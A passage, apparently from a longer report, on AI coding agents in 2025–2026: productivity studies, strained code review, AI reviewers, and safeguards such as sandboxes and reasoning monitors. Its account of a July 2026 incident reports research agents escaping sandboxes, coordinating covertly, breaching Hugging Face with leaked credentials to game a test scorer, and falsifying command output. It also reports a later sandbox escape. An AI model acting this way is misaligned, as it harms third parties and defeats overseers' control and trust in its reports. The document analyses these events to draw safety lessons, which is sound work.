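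Evidence from the years of code completion is mixed. The company GitClear reported that programmers rewrote and duplicated more code after Copilot appeared, but it couldn't tell which projects used Copilot. Xiao and colleagues examined projects that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot and found no significant change in how much code people rewrote.

### Whether developers work faster

Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that Copilot cut the time for writing a small web server by more than half. METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025), tested harder work. Sixteen experienced developers did real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools, mostly Cursor, for each task.

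The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time a tool saves them. According to Robbes and colleagues, the developers accepted only 44% of the AI's code and spent 9% of their time waiting for it. The researchers blamed inefficient delegation, among other things.

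What the developers already knew helps explain the difference from the Copilot trial. Someone who has worked on a program for years can often make a change faster than he can explain it, while a freelancer writing a standard web server has no such advantage over the model. A study of 19 Cursor users by Kumar and others is consistent with this explanation. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and developers who handed over a whole task did worse than those who split it into parts.

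The METR trial is a poor guide to current agents. Its developers used tools from early 2025, and they used them interactively instead of leaving them to work alone. METR began a second trial but didn't complete it, because more and more developers refused to work without AI. The results it did collect tended to show a speed-up.

That refusal reduces the number of participants and can also bias the result. The developers who expect to lose most by giving up AI are the most likely to refuse, so those who remain may be the ones it helps least, and the measured speed-up would then be too small. But others might refuse out of habit or because they find the work more pleasant with AI, and the first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. The second trial therefore suggests that agents had begun to save experienced developers time, but gives no reliable figure for how much.

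### From commits to finished programs

At GitHub's conference in October 2026, Microsoft's Jay Parikh said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," but GitHub's statistics mostly measure code rather than completed work. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives 1.4 billion commits for April 2026, 2.9 billion for August and 7.4 billion for September.

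Developers probably did not get two and a half times as much done in September as in August. Commits are a particularly bad measure of output because agents differ in how often they save their work. According to Amplifying, Google's agent Jules makes about 3.4 commits per pull request and Copilot's agent about 2, while the Replit agent makes one after every prompt. A change in how often one popular agent commits could therefore add a huge number of commits without adding any features.

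The growth gets smaller at each step towards a finished change. In September 2026 there were more than five times as many commits as a year before, 4.9 times as many pushes and nearly four times as many merged pull requests, according to Kumari. The growth in merges is still large, but a merged pull request may belong to a program that only its owner runs, or that its owner abandons after a weekend.

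According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. A release is closer to what users want than a commit is, because somebody has decided that the program is ready for them. Downloads depend on users, who need only so much new software.

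The figures are consistent with the shop's bug fix, where writing the two lines was only one step of many. If an agent speeds up only the writing, the other steps take as long as before, and more changes have to wait for the same reviewer. But the extra code may still be useful even if downloads don't rise. A company's internal tools have no public downloads, and a security fix can be valuable without attracting new users.

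More code also takes more hardware to store and test. GitHub added 4 million processor cores in 2026, partly because a single push can make testing and scanning services read the code thousands of times.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

A company that builds an agent can observe how it uses that agent more closely than any outsider can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

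Anthropic's figure is a share of merged code, regardless of who began the work, while GitHub's 40% is a share of pull requests, regardless of how much of the draft survived. A share of code can also overstate the share of work if agents write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. Anthropic's figure shows little about autonomy, because an engineer who dictates every change and one who hands over a whole project for the afternoon could both report that Claude had written all of their code.

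In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to capture this difference by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" refers to a level that Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise the work. The 26% is far below the 80%, as one would expect if Claude writes most of the code for projects that people still direct.

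Anthropic measured both figures itself, and outsiders can't inspect the code or the projects behind them. It also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If a newer model gives higher ratings than an older one for the same work, the index can rise even if Claude leads no more of it than before.

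## Who reviews code written by agents, 2025 and 2026

Agents can open as many pull requests as their users ask for, but reviewers have no more hours than before. Code review is meant to catch faults before a merge, but *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises earlier research in which most review findings made the code easier to understand and change, without affecting what the program did for its users. At Microsoft, reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team and turned up alternative solutions, and the reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

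Judging whether a change is right often takes knowledge from outside the change. The reviewer of the shop's repair can see that returning 0 stops the crash, but to judge whether 0 is right, she may need to know that a monthly report also calls `average` and would count every new customer as spending nothing.

Farrag measured how often reviewers' comments name existing code outside the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories, 6.5% did, and the true share is probably higher because the method misses many references. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in repositories with ten times as many code files, which would raise 6.5% to about 8.6%. The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people. Reviewers of larger projects therefore seem to supply more knowledge of the rest of the code, whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

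### A queue with twice as many changes

Suppose the shop's programmers submit 20 changes a week, a review takes half an hour on average, and their colleagues have 12 hours a week for reviewing. That is enough for 24 reviews, so they keep up. Then the team starts using agents and submits 40 changes a week, with no more time for review. The backlog then grows by 16 changes a week. After ten weeks 160 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven weeks for review.

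Delays start well before the team runs out of hours. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to finished review:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where μ is the number of changes the team can review per week and λ is the number that arrive. With 20 arrivals, T is a quarter of a week. With 23 it is a whole week, although the reviewers could still handle every change.

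At 40 changes a week, the team can spend eight more hours reviewing, cut the average review from 30 minutes to 18, leave 16 changes unreviewed, or have software do some of the reviewing. A real company in this position seems to have done all four.

### One company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

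The company's total rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing rose 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
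| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21% as the total number of pull requests tripled, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people reviewed less carefully. If the 39% applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests with such a comment grew by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Nearly all the additional pull requests had no human comment, and the number of pull requests without one roughly quadrupled.

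The share of reverts did not rise, and developers' follow-up bug fixes after AI-written changes increased no more than follow-up features. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It can't rule out a gradual decline, because people revert only the changes whose faults they notice, and neither measure shows whether the code has become harder to maintain.

Careful review also remained slower than before the increase, when nine in ten pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish nine in ten peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent time for all merged pull requests recovered because more of them received no such comment.

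He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools, promoted them heavily and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI, rather than the full 2.09-fold increase.

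### How many agent changes nobody reviews

Two studies of public projects give very different figures for unreviewed changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agents' pull requests without human review fell from over 50% to about 12%, close to the 14% for people's.

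| | Duma and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | At least 100 stars | At least 10 stars, with pull requests by both agents and people |
| Pull requests | 33,596 by agents, merged or not | Merged ones only, from 2,860 repositories |
| Period | Around mid-2025, as one total | Month by month, to February 2026 |
| Counts as unreviewed | No review comment from a person or an AI tool | No review by any person |
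| Result | 61.4% | Over 50%, falling to about 12% |

Later papers often cite the first study as showing that most agent changes get no human review. That is correct, and the figure is 84% when the 23% reviewed only by AI tools are included. This figure also includes abandoned pull requests that nobody needed to read and pull requests approved without a comment. The second study leaves out abandoned work and counts a comment from the developer who started the agent as human review. The two studies' results for mid-2025 are fairly close, so much of the remaining difference is probably a real change over the following months.

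The low overall figure seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In repositories where Duma and colleagues also had people's pull requests to compare, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the others. In the remaining repositories, by subtraction, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests.

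It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. On average across projects, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of people's. If the agent is the author, the developer who started it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, compared with 48% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. Both views are partly right for the shop's bug, because the programmer reads the agent's two lines afresh but is unlikely to question why they return 0 if he told the agent to do that.

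*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the stricter definition, a formal review by someone other than the author, to AI developers' repositories. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific agent users probably caused it.

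*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, although the pull requests were no smaller. Over the same period, the approval rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but the pattern also fits the "rubber stamping" that Feng and colleagues warned about. This could happen even as the no-review rate falls, because a team can review more of its agents' changes while checking each one less closely.

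### Missing tests and unmeasured speed-ups

A change that comes with good evidence takes less time to review. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests. They expected agents to leave out evidence of testing more often, but their tool detected this omission more often in the human pull requests, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The result is weak evidence in either direction, because the tool's judgements matched human ones in only 4 to 60% of cases, below the 80% they had required, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other.

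A program can pass its tests without being any faster, so claims about speed need a different kind of evidence. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. The agents changed tests in 37% of these fixes and included a performance test or benchmark in 11%. People also often leave out tests, and in an earlier study only 15% of their performance fixes came with a test change.

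In one case, the agent Devin reported that its change cut the time for a calculation in the scheduling program Cal.com from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened.

The researchers then ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine showed no clear gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. All 30 included test changes, so they aren't a random sample, but one might have expected them to be better than average. Maintainers merged fixes with tests no more often than those without, but were much more likely to accept a fix if the agent had a good record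 in their project.

### Smaller, stacked changes

One proposed remedy is to split a large change into a stack of small pull requests, each built on the one before. Farrag reviews research that gives this idea some indirect support. The share of useful review comments falls as a change touches more files, and projects merge agents' larger pull requests less often. But large changes may simply be harder, so neither result shows that splitting the same change helps. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as the company adopted AI.

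Splitting a change into smaller pull requests makes the code easier to read, but a person still has to decide whether each part is right and whether the parts work together, which may be harder to see across separate pull requests. In the queue example, splitting saves time only if six reviews of 100 lines take less time than one of 600.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers can comment on every change within minutes, and some may also approve changes. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, while GitHub's reviewer can approve pull requests.

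Giving AI reviewers that power looks premature. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were marked wrong, and the models accepted between 45% and 78% of them. Some of the accepted patches may have been correct but failed overly strict tests. The models named the actual defect more often when they used more reasoning effort.

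AI reviewers also focus on different things than people do. In a sample of 2,000 AI reviews from one system, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found that 2.0% of the output concerned security, compared with 19.1% for people, and 16.2% concerned code design, compared with 3.6% for people. Engineers acted on the AI's security comments about as often as on human ones, so better instructions might fix much of this difference.

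A more fundamental objection, which *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) develops, is that a writer and a reviewer from the same family of models may share blind spots. Suppose the agent's own checks miss 30% of faults and the reviewer also misses 30%. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{agent misses}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses} \mid \text{agent missed})$$

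If their mistakes are independent, this is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, but it stays at 30% if the reviewer misses exactly what the agent missed.

In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that had proven security flaws and recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Evidently, they can detect many flaws that they fail to avoid when writing code. But all 89 pieces were flawed, so the test could not measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

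*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects for Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, probably because Claude had already caught most of the errors it could find, while Codex had left more for a second look. How much a reviewer adds may therefore depend as much on how thoroughly the first model checked its code as on whether the two models are related. GitHub data can't settle the question because, as *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out, the public record rarely shows which model was used or which defects were present.

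Even if an AI reviewer's errors are independent of the coding agent's, it can only compare the code with what somebody has written down. It might find that the monthly report also calls `average`, but it can't determine what the shop wants a new customer to see unless the issue or another document specifies it.

### Stronger tests

More tests would catch some of what reviewers miss, including some of the 14 behaviour changes that nobody had tested for. But people still have to choose the test inputs and decide which results are right.

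When agents write the tests as well as the code, the tests need particularly careful review. If an agent guesses that an empty list should give 0 and nobody reads its test, later changes will have to conform to that guess. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' merged pull requests for tests had no human review, compared with 25% of those for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share without human review was between 8% and 14% for every type.

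### Proof against a written specification

A formal proof covers every possible input. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a program then checks that the code always satisfies it. Ignoring rounding errors, a specification for `average` could be:

$$\text{average}(x)\cdot \text{len}(x) = \text{sum}(x) \ \text{ if } x \text{ is not empty}, \qquad \text{average}([\,]) = 0$$

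With a valid proof, nobody would have to read the function to know that it meets these two conditions. But the programmer still chooses the second condition, and no proof can show that it suits the shop. If someone forgot the first condition, a function that always returned 0 would also have a valid proof. The reviewer now has to check the specification instead of the code, which is less work when the specification is much shorter.

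*Broken by Default* used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to prove that generated code contained particular security flaws. Such a proof settles one narrow question about a piece of code, whereas a full proof has to cover everything in the specification. There is little evidence yet on how much review time full proofs would save on ordinary pull requests. A specification for a whole account page would be long, and somebody would have to review that too.

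### Limits on who may open pull requests

Projects can also reduce the number of changes they receive. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) reports that a major hosting platform now lets projects turn off pull requests, accept them only from collaborators, or cap how many an outsider can have open at once. These settings filter changes by who submits them, so reviewers must still judge the code that gets through. They save maintainers time but turn away some good contributions. They don't help a company whose own engineers submit the extra changes.

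*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a milder approach, in which projects accept AI-assisted work but require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result. Projects that adopted such policies saw more disclosure and more extensive discussion in reviews, though projects that already cared about review may have been more likely to adopt them.

Newcomers' work may deserve closer review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for changes made without AI.

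Zhang and Sun propose that projects stop accepting outsiders' code. Instead, a contributor would submit the reasoning, tests and failed attempts behind a change, and the project's own agent would write the code again under the project's rules. They have tried this only in a small simulation with seven past pull requests, and they don't claim that it saves work.

### Whether review can keep pace

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit discussions to find out why programmers disagree about review. Pessimists argue that the number of reviews a team can do grows with the number of people, while agents let each person produce many times more code. Overloaded reviewers skim, so they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing later changes.

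Agents' changes may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but did find that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge.

The optimists reply that people never needed to read every change with equal care. A team can have software check routine changes and require a person's approval for risky ones, such as those to the shop's payment code. The falling no-review rate partly supports this view, since it shows that projects can start reviewing a larger share of changes within months, even as agents' output grows.

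Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by keeping pace. It seems quite possible to give every change some kind of check, but having people read every change carefully looks unrealistic at the present rate of growth. Even a company with ample money and motivation didn't manage it. Much therefore depends on whether the unread changes are harmless. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

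## Keeping an agent within its task, 2025 and 2026

Tests and code review cover only the finished change, so they would miss an agent that had uploaded the shop's customer database along the way. Companies therefore also need safeguards that limit or record what an agent does while it works, though each of these can miss something too.

| Safeguard | At the shop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
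| Restricted permissions | The agent can read the code but not the customer database | Damage within the agent's rights, and passwords in files it can read |
| Isolated environment (sandbox) | The agent works on a virtual computer without internet access | Flaws in the sandbox or in any service connected to it |
| Approval prompts | The programmer must agree before the agent runs a command | Anything he approves out of habit |
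| Action log | The shop can look up every command afterwards | It prevents nothing, and it misleads if the agent can alter it |
| Monitoring | Software checks the agent's commands and written reasoning and raises an alarm | Plans the model doesn't write down, and alarms nobody acts on |
| Stop and undo | The programmer ends the run and restores the old files | Data that has already left the shop |

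Sandboxes protect well but make an agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability the agent needs. For example, an agent that installs other software needs a connection to wherever that software is stored.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning is informative. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out, a difference that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability. If a grader penalises a model during training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop writing about it and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends that automatic graders have no access to the reasoning.

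### How closely users supervise agents

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but people who approve nearly every prompt can easily stop reading them.

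Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces most of the prompts, the default for most of its subscription plans. The company reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. These are the vendor's own figures, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have already been more productive. Manual review is also an easy standard to beat if people approve nearly everything.

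Anthropic has also studied how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder reports that new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share is over 40% by about 750 sessions, and that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%.

These two trends are consistent, because programmers who have turned off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad command in advance and have to interrupt the agent instead. More interruptions therefore needn't mean less trust. Even the experienced users let the agent work uninterrupted in about nine turns out of ten, and the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

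### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to get a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. But they could all reach Artifactory, a service they used to install software packages.

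About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. On 8 July some of them began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and others found a way through it to the internet. There they came across Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

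Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work.

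Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left the message board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, even though they often recognised in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task.

### What drove the attack

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in the specified program. Their written reasoning, which is the best evidence of why they did it, suggests that they were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

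Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

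This was reward hacking, like the benchmark cheating and evaluator gaming described earlier, but it did harm outside the test. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Earlier training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

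Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their outside investigation at length. They worked at OpenAI for six days, without payment, on data that OpenAI selected and supplied, and they couldn't run the research model themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

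OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

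### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. The table follows its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July failure didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they needn't stop the test |
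| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator rights | They took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the test, and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

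Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is the clearest case of failing to act, since the monitoring worked and the staff had found the cause. They had no rule that such an alert must stop the run.

OpenAI already had software that monitored written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had since improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is little evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

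Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified the output of some of its commands. All of these cases were small tests, but the investigators might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators.

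Stopping the agents took longer than stopping one test. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 23 July, they reported that they had shut down everything that used models from the research model's family. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

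The incident isn't a good measure of the risk in ordinary use, because a customer's coding agent normally has protections that these agents lacked and its task usually has a solution. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own result, and its technical report describes similar experiments with its coding product as preliminary. Even after a hundredfold reduction, some attacks could still occur at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

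### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. The company now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average rate of the July message board, agents would post roughly 280 messages and files in those 30 minutes.

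In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the improved environment. They escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across tasks. The company repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, so finding it also helped people outside the company.

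OpenAI has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow releases but make it more confident that it can proceed safely.

By November OpenAI was training its most advanced models with no live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't include any time that passes before a person or program gives the order.

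### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to justify a large reinforcement learning run in writing before continuing it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. They put the burden of proof on the developer to show that the system is safe.

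For a training run, the evidence would cover several of the safeguards in the first table. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make AI models safer* lists records that nobody can alter, live monitoring, and tests in which the company's own models repeatedly try to break out of the sandbox. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody confirmed a high-priority alert in time. That rule and working monitors would have made the June alert harder to dismiss.

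The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases a goal it is working towards and admits they can't yet be as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The reviewers in the proposal work for the company that wants to train the model.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

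Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check if they have enough access. METR wants investigators to be able to determine whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The six-day investigation covered neither question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

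A separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards by METR and Redwood Research, published on 22 October, found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident was not the only one, though that number doesn't show how serious the others were.

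### Slower development or better containment

Much of what went wrong in July was ordinary. Many agents shared one credential, the monitors were off, and staff let a suspicious test continue. The research model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it wasn't far beyond OpenAI's released systems. This supports the view that companies mainly need to apply the safeguards they already have. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, which would let protection improve along with the models' abilities.

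Events since July are reason to doubt that containment is enough. Agents found a new way out within days after Artifactory was repaired. Another model reached the internet in September, after a month of stricter rules, and OpenAI's own agents and outside evaluators then found further weaknesses. A more capable model may find gaps that people don't know about and so haven't repaired.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since argued more generally for limits, saying that even a model that fully shares people's intentions could escape their control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set threshold,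 and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. A few hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed laws on the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

Such limits need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is closely related to the cross-entropy that Hindle and colleagues used for code. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

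A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors without making them any safer. This is one reason to want binding rules, which Lehane (2026) requested from the US Congress on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. However, OpenAI's proposal for limits leaves open who would enforce them.

Some slowing seems justified, because OpenAI needed its pauses to build and test better containment. A slower pace alone would have done little in July, when the monitoring software existed but nobody had turned it on for the test. The lesson for an ordinary software team is closer to the containment view: the team should give the agent few permissions, keep the log where the agent can't change it, and decide beforehand which alerts end a run.

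### Who answers for faulty code

An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Many open-source projects hold the person who submits the code responsible. The Linux kernel's rules on coding assistants, for example, forbid agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the change. The human submitter must add it, review all the generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

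Such a rule gives maintainers someone to question and, if necessary, exclude. It doesn't compensate users, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability for damage. European Union law puts more of the burden on companies that supply software commercially.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most software and connected devices on the EU market. A manufacturer must design its product to be secure, check the components it takes from others, and deal with security flaws throughout a support period. A company is the manufacturer if it develops a product, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The Act makes no exception for code that an agent wrote. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties apply from 11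 December 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that its programmers reviewed the agent's code thoroughly.

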